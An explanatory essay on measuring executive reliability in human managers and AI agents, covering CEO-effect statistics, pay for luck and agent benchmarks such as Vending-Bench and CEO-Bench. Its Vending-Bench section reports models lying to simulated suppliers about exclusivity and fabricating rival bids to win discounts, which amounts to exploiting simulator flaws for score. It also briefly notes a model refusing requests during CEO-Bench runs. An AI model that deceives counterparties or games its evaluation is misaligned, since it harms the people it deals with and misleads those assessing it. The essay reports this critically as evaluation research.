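# Measuring executive-level reliability in managers and AI agents

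## Executive work and the problem of finding a standard to judge it by

Executive-level reliability is the ability to keep making sound judgements, with few serious failures, over many linked and loosely specified decisions whose results arrive late. Boards look for it in chief executives, and AI developers now want to know how much of it their systems have. Psychologists and economists have tried for about a century to measure how well managers perform. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding, before measuring anything, what good performance is and what counts as evidence of it.

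Hewlett-Packard's purchase of Autonomy, a British software company, is very hard to judge. In 2011 HP announced that it would pay $11 billion for the company. The aim, according to Invezz's *HPE suffered £730 million loss in Autonomy deal with Mike Lynch* (2025), was to reposition HP in high-margin software. HP later wrote $8.8 billion off Autonomy's value and accused Mike Lynch, Autonomy's co-founder and chief executive, and Sushovan Hussain, its finance chief, of fraudulently inflating its results. Lynch blamed HP for what ITPro's *HP wins fraud case against Autonomy co-founder Mike Lynch* quotes him as calling "buyer's remorse coupled with management failings".

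How we judge HP's executives depends on which account is true. If Autonomy's figures were false, the executives may have made a reasonable decision on bad information. If Lynch was right, they either made a bad purchase or mismanaged a good one. HP sued in 2015. The trial ran from March 2019 to January 2020, and the ruling on liability, mostly in HP's favour, came in May 2022 and ran to over 800,000 words (Brick Court Chambers, *Quantum judgment in HP/Autonomy fraud trial*, 2025). A US criminal trial meanwhile cleared Lynch of fraud. The Law Gazette reported a provisional end to the English litigation in 2026, some fifteen years after the deal.

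In 2025 the judge put HP's loss at around £730 million ($985 million), far less than the $4 billion HP had claimed, according to Insurance Journal's *HP Lost £730 Million After Buying Mike Lynch's Autonomy, Judge Says* (2025). Profit's *Hewlett Packard wins over £700 million in British software firm deal* (2025) explains that nearly £698 million of this was the difference between what HP paid and what it would have paid had it known Autonomy's true finances. Brandsit's *Autonomy cost HP too much* gives the two prices as £25.50 and £23 per share. The false accounts therefore explain about a tenth of the price, and the whole loss is roughly a ninth of the write-down. A price that was too high even on honest figures, poor handling after the purchase, a changed market or cautious accounting could each explain some of the rest of the write-down. The court did not have to divide the rest among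 these causes or rule on whether buying Autonomy was a good idea.

Most of what makes this decision hard to score is typical of executive work. A chief executive makes very few decisions of this size, so there is no long run of similar cases to average over. By contrast, a factory worker in Brown's textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* makes 22 to 24 valve stems an hour, each of which can be counted. The goal was also loose, because "reposition the company" doesn't specify what counts as success. The consequences were linked, since the price limited what HP could spend elsewhere and the value of the purchase depended on later choices about staff and products. The most important information was hidden from the people deciding, and the results took years to arrive.

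### The criterion problem

Industrial psychologists use the word *criterion* for the standard against which they judge performance, such as sales, profit or a supervisor's rating. The criterion problem is the difficulty of finding an adequate one. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991), part of a study of how the US military could measure job performance, calls it the "most fundamental problem" in research that checks tests against performance at work. In *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, Gottfredson (1991) explains that the problem is hard to solve because researchers can check a hiring test against later job performance, but generally have nothing further against which to check the measure of job performance.

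Personnel psychologists were slow to question their measures of performance. According to Gottfredson, personnel research began early in the twentieth century with employers who had alarming rates of accidents and staff turnover. These were obviously bad, so psychologists concentrated on tests that would predict them. By mid-century they had run hundreds of such studies, and it had become clear that they built the tests with far more care than the performance measures the tests were meant to predict. The psychologist Wherry complained in 1957 that the field did not know what it was doing but was "doing it very carefully". In *The Criterion Problem*, Austin and Villanova (1992) review the debate from 1917 onwards and describe a shift from "brute prediction" towards calls to validate the criteria themselves. They also find growing recognition that people judge performance from competing values.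 This matters a good deal for executives, because a shareholder and an employee can agree on every fact about a chief executive's year and still disagree about how good it was.

In 1949 the psychologist Thorndike gave the missing standard a name. The *ultimate criterion* is everything that good performance in the job would consist of. Thorndike called it "very complex and never completely accessible", in a phrase that Brown quotes. The *actual criterion* is whatever an organisation really measures. Three terms describe how the two relate:

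- *Criterion contamination* is the part of the measure that reflects something other than the performance of interest.
- *Criterion deficiency* is the part of good performance that the measure leaves out.
- *Relevance* is the overlap: the part of the measure that does reflect good performance.

Annual profit illustrates relevance, contamination and deficiency. Suppose a company's profit rises by $30 million in a year, and suppose (unrealistically) that an analyst can trace every dollar. A weaker currency added $18 million, which is contamination because the chief executive does not set exchange rates. Better pricing added $4 million, which is relevant. The last $8 million came from the chief executive's decision to put off maintenance. The saving is real, but this year's profit does not reflect the worn machinery, so the measure is deficient. Profit also leaves out whether the chief executive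 trained a successor or took a risk that happened not to go wrong. In Autonomy's case, the reported results were also partly false, which is a cruder kind of contamination.

Brown quantifies relevance as the percentage of variance in the ultimate criterion that the actual criterion accounts for. If profit correlated at 0.5 with true executive performance, its relevance would be 0.5 squared, or 25%. Nobody can calculate this percentage in practice, because nobody has scores on the ultimate criterion, so people have to argue for a measure's relevance from what they know about the job.

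They can sometimes show that it is limited, though. A meta-analysis by Bommer and colleagues, which Brown reports, found a corrected correlation of only 0.389 between objective measures of employees' performance and subjective ones such as ratings. Two measures that both tracked the ultimate criterion closely would have to track each other more closely than that. At least one of them, then, is a poor substitute for it, and the correlation alone gives no clue which. (Why raters disagree with one another is a separate matter.)

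The usual advice is to use several measures together. *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching note from SIOP, the main professional society for industrial psychologists, lists financial performance as one possible standard for an organisation, alongside operational efficiency and employees' attitudes. But combining measures means choosing weights, and the note counts improper weighting as a bias.

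Contamination does the most damage when the same irrelevant factor affects both the test and the criterion. The National Research Council's example is military training grades, which came largely from written exams. Verbal ability may count for more in those exams than it does on the job. An aptitude test that also depends on verbal ability will then predict the grades well and seem to predict job performance better than it does. A board can make the same mistake if it hires a chief executive for a record of high profits in a booming industry, then judges the choice by profits in that industry while the boom continues. The boom raises profits both times, which can mislead the board into thinking it is good at hiring.

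### Two meanings of reliability, and what validity applies to

"Reliability" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. The *reliability of a measure* is how far repeated measurements of the same performer agree. In classical test theory, as Gottfredson sets out, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of error)

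A reliability coefficient ranges from 0, when scores reflect only measurement error, to 1, when they contain none. It can be low even for physical tasks with clear instructions. The National Research Council reports hands-on tests of US Marine riflemen in which test-retest reliability was 0.73 for land navigation and 0.20 for the squad automatic weapon.

The *reliability of performance* is how consistently a performer succeeds and avoids serious failure. It can be low when the reliability of measurement is high, and vice versa. Suppose a manager approves twenty loans, and three auditors agree on which fifteen were sound and which five were reckless. The measurement is very reliable, but it shows that the manager is not. Suppose a second manager approves twenty sound loans, but the three auditors each apply a different standard of prudence and pass twenty, fourteen and nine of them. Their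 disagreement makes the measurement unreliable even though the manager is reliable.

It may be impossible to tell from scores alone whether the measure or the person being measured is inconsistent. Brown illustrates an unreliable measure with a typist who records 40, 110, 50, 90 and 76 words a minute. Poor timing could produce those scores, but so could an erratic typist timed accurately. Having two people time the same session would help distinguish the two, but a comparable second measurement is rarely available for an executive decision.

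*Validity* is how far the evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from a score. The same scores can support one conclusion and fail to support another, which is why Gottfredson describes validation as a process of testing hypotheses. The National Research Council gives an invented example of 400 workers whose test scores are low, middle or high. The correlation between test and job performance is 0.40, which would not be unusual in practice. Of the 100 workers with high scores, 98 turn out adequate or better, but only 15 turn out superior. An employer would therefore nearly always be right to conclude that a high scorer will do the job adequately, but usually wrong to conclude that the same worker will be outstanding. The other two high scorers are unacceptable, a failure rate that an employer filling a hundred junior posts might tolerate more easily than a board filling one senior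 post.

All of those percentages also depend on "adequate" and "superior" being accurate descriptions of how well people did the job. If those labels came from a contaminated criterion, the test also predicts the contamination.

### AI agents and the demand for a measure

An *AI agent* is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. It might search files, run a program and use the result to choose its next step. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is the *harness*, or scaffold. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading, so that people can compare agents. In SWE-bench, for example, the agent gets a real codebase and bug report, and it passes if its fix satisfies the project's own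 tests.

Benchmarks can also have criterion deficiency, even when the task has a narrow goal and a program can check the result in seconds. Anthropic's guide describes an airline-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and reached a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen. The solution was graded as a failure.

The two senses of reliability also apply to AI agents. A developer could run an agent ten thousand times and establish with very little error that it succeeds 75% of the time. If its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75 cubed, or about 42%. The measurement would be highly reliable, but few people would consider the agent reliable enough to run a department.

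According to the same guide, two experts judging a good task would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. This is sensible advice for building a benchmark, but it excludes decisions like the purchase of Autonomy almost by definition, and I suspect nobody has a quick solution.

Developers want to measure such work anyway, because their agents have not yet taken it over. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company's staff progress. Junior staff carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced staff receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks had reached 76% in May, as judged by another copy of Claude, but "large performance gaps" remained in choosing goals. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its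 AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's claim by September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, though the meaning of that figure depends heavily on what counts as leading. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a public reason for collecting such figures, which is that governments and outsiders need to see how far AI is building its own successors while they consider whether to slow the process down.

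Other developers are considering AI for management itself. In *My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman*, Cowen (2025) asked Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how long it would be before AIs mostly ran a significant division of the company. Altman answered "Some small single-digit number of years". He also imagines an AI chief executive that does the job better, as a thought experiment for designing the organisation.

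Many forecasters want to predict when AI will fully automate AI research, since that could speed up all further progress, and they often do so by extending a trend line. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* objects that these trends "lean heavily on easy-to-measure things" (a popular one is the length of task an agent can finish), when forecasters want to know how close AI is to doing the research. As a first attempt at a better measure, it divides the work of an AI company's researchers into over sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are the judgements of the people who drew up the list, so they have the same criterion problem as a supervisor's rating.

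Several research groups have studied executive work more directly by putting agents in charge of simulated companies, but they have not agreed on a standard. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent on the money its startup has left after a year. *CEO-Bench* (2026) tracks each company's cash on hand. *CEO Arena* (2026) compares an agent's returns with those of a reference policy running the same company, and also counts the effects on rivals and the market. An agent that enriched its own company while damaging the market could do well on *YC-Bench* and badly on *CEO Arena*.

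Executive-level reliability has no agreed definition, and Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper* that the AI industry lacks "even a good definition of reliability". The working definition given at the start counts costly failures separately and does not let large gains elsewhere cancel them out. An investor with shares in fifty startups might reasonably prefer a definition that lets gains offset failures.

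## Separating the decision-maker's contribution from luck and circumstance

Researchers compare many companies over many years and estimate how much of the variation in results is associated with the economy, the industry, the company and its chief executive. They rely on such comparisons because nobody can trace every dollar of a real company's profit to its cause, the way the analyst did in the invented example of the $30 million rise.

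### The CEO effect

Researchers usually start with return on assets (profit divided by assets) for each company in each year. They first fit an average for every calendar year, to capture booms and recessions, and note how much of the variation those averages explain. Then they add an average for every industry, then one for every company, and finally one for every chief executive. The extra variation that the last step explains is the *CEO effect*. An effect of 15% means that 15% of the variation in profitability is associated with who is in charge, after allowing for the year, the industry and the company, not that the chief executive generates 15% of the profit.

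Lieberson and O'Connor published the first study of this kind in 1972, covering 167 American companies from 1946 to 1965. *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance* (Hambrick and Quigley, 2014) lists their estimate as 14.5% of the variation in return on sales. Later American studies produced figures from 8.7% to 31.6%, mostly between 10% and 20%. *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) cites a typical one, which attributes 4% of the variation to the year, 12% to the industry, 19% to the company and 13% to the chief executive, and leaves 52% unexplained. The 1972 figure is imprecise because few companies then used the title of chief executive, so Lieberson and O'Connor counted a change of leader whenever either the president or the chairman changed.

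The order in which companies and chief executives are added to the analysis greatly affects the result, because few people run more than one company, so the averages for companies and for their leaders overlap. *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) reports a CEO effect of 52.8% when chief executives are added first and 18.0% when they are added last, as most researchers do.

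Even the lower figure may include a lot of chance. If luck moves a company's results by 10 points a year, the average over a four-year tenure will still move by about 5 points, and the standard method attributes that movement to the chief executive. Fitza (2014) argued in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* that this greatly inflates the CEO effect. Fitza kept the real list of companies and chief executives but replaced every profit figure with a random number. The true CEO effect in such data is zero, but the standard method gave an average of 13.3% over 100 trials, compared with 17.7% for the real profits. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% could clearly be distinguished from chance.

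The false effect comes from the number of averages fitted. In random data, each extra average explains about 1/N of the variation by chance, where N is the number of observations. Quigley and Graffin repeated Fitza's test with 3,627 chief executives in 1,399 companies, so the last step added 2,228 averages. They had 20,348 observations, and 2,228 divided by 20,348 is 11%, the same as the CEO effect they found in their random data.

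Subtracting this whole amount from the real estimate overcorrects, however. The random data are all noise, whereas noise makes up only about half of the variation in the real data, so the false effect there should be about half as large. Quigley and Graffin corrected for the false effect in two ways, with a standard adjustment for the number of averages and with a multilevel model. The model groups years under chief executives, chief executives under companies and companies under industries, and estimates the real variation at each level.

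| Method | CEO effect, real profits | CEO effect, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Adjusted for the number of averages | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

This deals with luck that changes from year to year, but some luck lasts for a whole tenure. As Quigley and Graffin acknowledge, a new chief executive may benefit from a product that a predecessor developed. Mary Barra, by contrast, inherited General Motors' recall of faulty ignition switches. Quigley and Graffin reply that such luck can hide an executive's distinctive performance as easily as create it, so it should cancel out over many executives. This reply seems weak to me in one important respect. The CEO effect is a variance, so good and bad luck need not cancel out.

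The variances of independent influences add, even though good and bad luck cancel in an average. If skill had a variance of 4 and tenure-long luck a variance of 5, the measured differences between executives would have a variance of 9. Luck would reduce that variance only if it tended to favour the worse executives.

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is "almost indistinguishable" from it, whichever method researchers use. The best evidence against a conclusion this strong comes from executives who have run two companies. Hambrick and Quigley describe a 2003 study in which Bertrand and Schoar found that these executives' effects on return on assets at one company correlated with their effects at the next. Luck specific to the first company shouldn't carry over to the second. But executives who get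 to run a second company are an unusual group, so the result may not hold for others.

Researchers also disagree about what to compare an executive with. Hambrick and Quigley give the example of a company that earns 4% a year for five years under one chief executive, 8% for ten years under a second, and 4% for five years under a third. The company's average is 6%, so the standard method credits the second executive with only 2 points, although profitability rose by 4. They propose comparing each executive with the company's condition on arrival and with the rest of the industry in the same year, which keeps the executive's own results out of the baseline. On one set of data, the standard method gave a CEO effect of 16.3%, a multilevel model 20.4% and their own method 38.5%. FORRT's *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance*, an entry in a catalogue of replications,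 records that Keller and colleagues broadly confirmed the high figure in a much larger sample in 2022. Replication can't show whether executives deserve this credit, because the new method also credits them with any company-specific luck after they arrive.

### How long a record a board would need

Even an exact CEO effect would describe executives in general, and a board has to judge one of them. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that skill differs between executives with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points of annual return, and that luck moves each year's return with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variances are then 4 and 100. Averaging over n years leaves the skill variance alone and divides the luck variance by n, so the formula for the reliability of a measure becomes:

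reliability of an n-year average = 4 ÷ (4 + 100/n)

This gives 0.04 after one year, 0.17 after five, 0.5 after twenty-five and 0.8 after a hundred. Quigley and Hambrick's data cover the average chief executive for between five and six years.

A reliability of 0.17 means that a board should discount a five-year record heavily. If an executive beats the average by 6 points a year, the best estimate of their skill is 1 point above average. If skill and luck both follow a bell curve, the more skilled of two executives will have the better five-year record only about 63% of the time. These figures assume that each year's luck is independent of the last. If the same luck lasted all five years, averaging would not help and the reliability would stay at 0.04.

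The dispute over the CEO effect is partly about which numbers belong in this formula. In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model, chief executives account for 21.8% of the variation in return on assets, and 50.9% is unexplained. If the first figure is all skill, a five-year record has a reliability of about 0.68 after removing the effects of year, industry and company, and a board could learn a fair amount from it. If only Fitza's 3.9% is skill and the rest of the measured CEO effect is noise, the reliability is about 0.27, and a board could learn rather little.

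### Whether boards allow for luck

If boards can observe luck, they can subtract it instead of waiting for it to average out. If industry conditions caused half of the luck variance in the example, subtracting their effect would raise the reliability of a five-year record from 0.17 to 0.29. Under simple economic theory, boards should do this when they set pay. An oil executive can't control the price of oil, so tying pay to it makes the pay riskier without improving the incentive.

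Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, tested whether boards follow the theory, starting with the 51 largest American oil companies from 1977 to 1994. They estimated how much of each company's performance the oil price predicted, then measured how pay responded to that part. If boards filtered out luck, pay wouldn't respond. But pay rose about 0.38% with a 1% rise in shareholder wealth in general, and about 0.35% when the oil price caused the rise. They found the same pattern in 792 large companies from 1984 to 1991, using exchange rates and industry averages as measures of luck.

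Boards may have good reasons to pay for luck. An oil boom may raise what rival companies would pay the executive, for instance, or a board may want its executive to anticipate and respond to changes in the oil price. But Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23% to 33%. If paying for luck were good policy, boards with strong owners would have little reason to do less of it.

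Later researchers claimed that boards reward good luck more than they punish bad luck. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, reproduced this result with the usual method, but it disappeared in data from later years and after small changes to the analysis. They point out that a researcher must make at least 17 decisions to separate luck from skill and relate both to pay, and they found no such asymmetry across more than 200 combinations of these decisions. Their result is compatible with the original finding that pay follows luck, since pay could rise with good luck as much as it falls with bad luck.

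The evidence on dismissals is less settled. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009 and found that a fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability that a board would force its chief executive out. Fee, Hadlock, Huang and Pierce dispute this in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Luck and CEO Turnover*. In their data, which include almost every change of chief executive at listed American companies from 1990 onwards, industry returns predicted departures only when the analysis relied on press reports to decide who had been fired, gave extreme results a lot of weight and used certain nonlinear models. Journalists may be quicker to call a departure a firing when an industry is doing badly, which would bias the record of dismissals too. By contrast, poor stock performance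 relative to the industry predicted departures in every model tested.

### Chance, harnesses and simulated suppliers

An AI agent's score can also depend on things other than the agent's ability. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a good example because it resembles a small business and produces a single profit figure. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if the agent misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the money in its account at the end, averaged over five runs.

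The same model can finish with quite different amounts, since deliveries may arrive late, suppliers may go out of business and the model's own output varies. When GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard, its average was $15,515 ± $1,074. Claude Opus 5 followed with $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 ± $1,181. The table has no key to the ± figures. They could be standard deviations, which describe the spread between runs, or standard errors, which describe the uncertainty in the average. With five runs, a standard error is less than half the corresponding standard deviation, so the choice affects which models really differ:

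- Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are too close to separate on either reading, because their averages differ by only $245.
- GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 is about four times the uncertainty in the difference if the figures are standard deviations, which is convincing. If they are standard errors, it is only 1.8 times, which is too little to rely on with five runs each.
- GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 holds up on both readings, because Opus 4.7's figure is steadier than that of Opus 5.

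Andon Labs could narrow the uncertainty with more runs, which boards cannot do. But every run uses the same harness and simulator, so averaging more runs does not remove their influence, just as averaging a manager's results over a whole tenure does not remove luck that lasts throughout it.

An agent's results depend partly on its harness, much as an executive's depend partly on the company they inherit. In the second version of the test, Andon Labs gave agents better note-taking and reminder tools but also made suppliers less trustworthy and deliveries less dependable. A change in a model's balance between the two versions is therefore weak evidence about the model itself. Comparisons within one version are fairer, although a model that comes second with these tools might come first with others. Developers can check this by running the same model in several harnesses, but a similar check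 is rarely possible for executives because very few of them run several companies.

Flaws in the simulator are harder to detect. Suppose a simulated supplier normally charges $1.00 a unit and offers $0.60 to a customer who promises to buy 500 units a month. The agent makes the promise by email, buys 100 units and never orders again. A real supplier could put the volume in a contract and bill the customer for the missing $40, or refuse to deal with it again. If the simulated supplier responds only to the wording of the email, and the simulation never compares the promise with later orders, the agent keeps the $40 and its score rises as though it had shown business skill.

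Something like this appears to have happened. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. The supplier cut its price by 40%, although the model had bought from competitors and went on to place only one more order. Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., described the model as "lying to suppliers about exclusivity". Other models have used similar tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 inventing a lower quote from a rival distributor, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids.

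It is unclear how much money these tactics add. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was less deceptive than earlier models and earned less, but the models differ in many other ways that could explain the gap. Real suppliers also sometimes fall for a bluff, so part of the gain might carry over outside the simulation. Andon Labs could measure the part that wouldn't by repeating the test with suppliers that check a customer's order history before offering a discount.

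### Leaked answers and human baselines

Developers train AI models on text from across the internet, which may include the answers to a test. A model can then pass by remembering a solution that it couldn't have worked out. Suppose an agent can solve half of a set of tasks without having seen the solutions. If the solutions to a third of the tasks have leaked into its training data, and it solves 90% of that third, its score rises from 50% to about 63%. Researchers could mistake the extra 13 points for progress if an earlier model had not seen the same solutions.

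Public solutions are one of several problems critics have raised with the task set used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR uses the tasks to estimate an agent's time horizon, which expresses its ability as a length of human working time. In the version that critics examined, 97 of the 170 tasks came from HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks. METR acknowledges that about 34% of the tasks in the full collection have public solutions. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* identified 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks in METR's test. Eleven of those families had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Models could therefore have seen many of the answers, but these counts don't establish how many they remembered or how much that raised their scores.

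Developers can also raise a score without leaked answers, by training on similar problems. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks that would take a person between one and four hours, the range in which the best models were improving during 2025. The task descriptions were public, and many tasks involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning, which developers had commercial reasons to work on anyway. With so few tasks, solving one or two more could raise a model's time horizon noticeably.

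METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication. Some of its staff replied to *How to game the METR plot*, speaking for themselves. One showed that the exponential trend survives when researchers fit a different curve to the data. Another, who co-wrote METR's original paper, agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was one of the main reasons people misread the results. Their replies did not address leaked answers.

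Witkin's other main complaint is about the people whose working times METR used as a baseline. METR had only about three successful attempts per task, mostly by engineers from its staff's professional network. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, although it also offered bonuses for speed. More seriously, when METR compared engineers on problems from its own codebase, those who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the baseline engineers. A task that METR counts as five hours long might therefore take a specialist one hour or less.

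Whether this is an error depends on the conclusion being drawn. An agent that has never seen a codebase is in much the same position as an engineer new to it, so the new engineer's slower times are a reasonable standard for comparing the two, but a poor guide to whether the agent could replace the engineer who already maintains the code.

METR argued in its paper that the trend would matter even if its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten. That is correct if every task's time is off by the same factor. If all the times are five times too long, a rise in an agent's time horizon from one hour to four becomes a rise from 12 minutes to 48, which is still a quadrupling. Witkin objects that expertise probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. If the one-hour task really takes a specialist 30 minutes and the four-hour task takes 48 minutes, the horizon has grown by only 60%.

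## Simulated companies and what a profit score leaves out

Giving every candidate the same job removes many of the differences in circumstance that make managers hard to compare. Employers can't give each applicant a division to run, so some use simulations. In an *assessment centre*, candidates for management spend a day or more on exercises while trained assessors watch. In one common exercise, the in-tray, the candidate plays the replacement for a manager who has left suddenly, and has an hour or two to work through a pile of letters and memos, deciding what to answer, delegate or put off. In another, the candidate meets an actor playing an angry customer or a struggling employee. AT&T began putting its young managers through such exercises in 1956.

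### Ratings that cluster by exercise

After each exercise, the assessors rate every candidate on several qualities, such as planning, judgement and sensitivity to other people. If the ratings capture those qualities, someone who scores well for planning in the in-tray should usually score well for planning in the meeting too. Sackett and Dreher tested this in 1982 with data from three organisations. They found that a candidate's planning score in one exercise tended to be a poor guide to their planning score in another, but a much better guide to their sensitivity score in the same exercise. Later researchers have found the same pattern many times. A low planning score may therefore reflect a poor performance in one exercise rather than a general weakness in planning.

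Defenders of assessment centres reply that candidates' scores differ between exercises because their behaviour does. Someone can be well organised alone at a desk and muddled in a heated meeting, and accurate assessors would then give that person different scores. Lance made this case in 2008. Lievens had published some evidence for it in 2002, finding that assessors' ratings agreed across exercises for candidates who had behaved consistently. On this view, it is a mistake to treat planning as a single quality that a person shows in every situation.

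Kuncel and Sackett pointed out in 2014 that employers normally combine ratings from several exercises, which reduces the influence of any single exercise. In an invented example, general planning ability has a variance of 1, and the part specific to any one exercise has a variance of 3. General planning ability then accounts for a quarter of the variance in ratings from a single exercise. Averaging over six exercises reduces the exercise-specific variance to 3/6, or 0.5, so general planning ability accounts for 1 ÷ 1.5, or two-thirds. This works only if the six exercises differ, because repeating the same in-tray exercise six times would leave the exercise-specific variance at 3.

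### Running NovaMind for 500 days

An AI agent that does well in a simulated company may be good at running companies in general, or only at running that one. *CEO-Bench*, built by three Princeton researchers, puts the agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers. Each simulated week, the agent writes programs that can search 19 tables of company records and use 34 tools any number of times to set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add server capacity or negotiate with large customers. The agent then advances the simulation to the next week. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. Otherwise, the score is the company's cash after 500 days.

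Most of what the agent needs to know is hidden. The customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a maximum price, and a minimum quality that rises with the price. For example, a customer might want a quality of at least 50 at $20 a month and at least 70 at $35. That customer would buy a product with a quality of 60 at $20 but not at $35. If a competitor then raises the customer's expectations to 65 at $20, the customer will cancel when the next bill is due. The agent sees the cancellation, perhaps weeks after it decided to skimp on development, and has to work out the reason from sales records and complaints on a simulated social network.

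Fixed rules decide almost all of this. The researchers avoided using language models to play the customers because in Vending-Bench an agent could be rewarded for making an empty promise to a simulated supplier. This narrowed the simulation, which leaves out compliance, security and fundraising. It also represents the product by its quality alone, because the researchers had no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for changing the product. The agent therefore never decides what the company should make, which many boards would consider the most important decision.

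The researchers tested 16 models, three times each. The revised results include these:

| | Cash after best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15,756,408 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 |

Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run above $1 million. The three models that never went bankrupt each lost more than half of their starting cash in every run.

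The ranking uses each model's best run, which is a strange way to assess an executive. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second even though it went bankrupt around day 190 in two of its three runs. An investor with money in many companies might still want it, because its average is about $3.8 million even with each bankruptcy counted as zero, ten times Qwen 3.7 Max's best result. A board with only one company to protect would be more concerned about the two bankruptcies.

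All three runs also use the same random seed, the number from which the simulator generates its chance events. The agent therefore faces the same underlying market each time. For example, paid market research always uncovers new customer groups in the same order. The runs still differ because the model's own choices vary, but this is close to giving a manager the same in-tray exercise three times. The results give some idea of how erratic a model is in this market, but very little of how it would do in another.

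Results from another simulated business suggest that this matters. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about $10,900 and $9,600 in Andon Labs' vending-machine test, but their best results running NovaMind differ by a factor of 160. As with assessment centres, this inconsistency could mean that the tests are noisy, or that running a vending machine and growing a software company require different abilities.

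### A simple program in first place

The rule-based program at the top of the table uses no language model. It keeps prices, usage limits and the quality tier of its product fixed, concentrates advertising and development on a few customer groups, and buys server capacity based on recent use. It does not negotiate or write strategy memos.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The researchers tested many settings for the program and reported the best in hindsight, while each model had three attempts at an unfamiliar market. Even so, the result weakens the claim that a high score requires what the researchers call "steering intelligence", because a program that cannot adapt its strategy outscored every agent that could. They estimate that an ideal strategy could reach roughly $2.2 billion, about 140 times the program's total, so skilled adaptation may well raise profits above the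 range that current models have reached, though nobody has yet shown this.

The harness also affects the scores. Two open-source harnesses handled the model's memory too unreliably for a 500-day run, so the researchers wrote their own. It wipes the agent's history at the start of each simulated week and keeps only the instructions and a notes file that the agent maintains. When the researchers ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding harnesses, both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and did worse. The researchers suspect that these harnesses' instructions steer the models towards software engineering. A business that wants an agent would probably start with a commercial harness like these, and might get much worse results than those in the table.

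### How the results changed between versions

In the first version of the paper, only Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 finished above $1 million, and both beat the rule-based program. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* described their totals as similar, although Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers halfway through and GPT-5.5 had kept its own. The June 2026 *CEO-Bench* project page added Claude Fable 5, which was the only model to finish above $1 million more than once. In the revised results, GPT-5.5 ranks twelfth out of 16, and the rule-based program beats every model.

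Some of the changes are easy to explain. The revised table includes newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5's June result also came partly from Claude Opus 4.8, which received some requests after Fable refused them in two of its three runs. The other run stopped because Fable refused a request.

GPT-5.5's fall is more puzzling, since adding competitors to a table can't reduce its cash. New runs could do so by chance. On the June page, it beat $1 million in one run out of three. If that is its true success rate, three new runs would all fail about 30% of the time (two-thirds cubed). It is unclear whether the researchers also changed the simulator or found better settings for the program. A large change between versions is unsurprising with so few runs and a ranking that depends on the luckiest of them.

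### Solo play and shared competition

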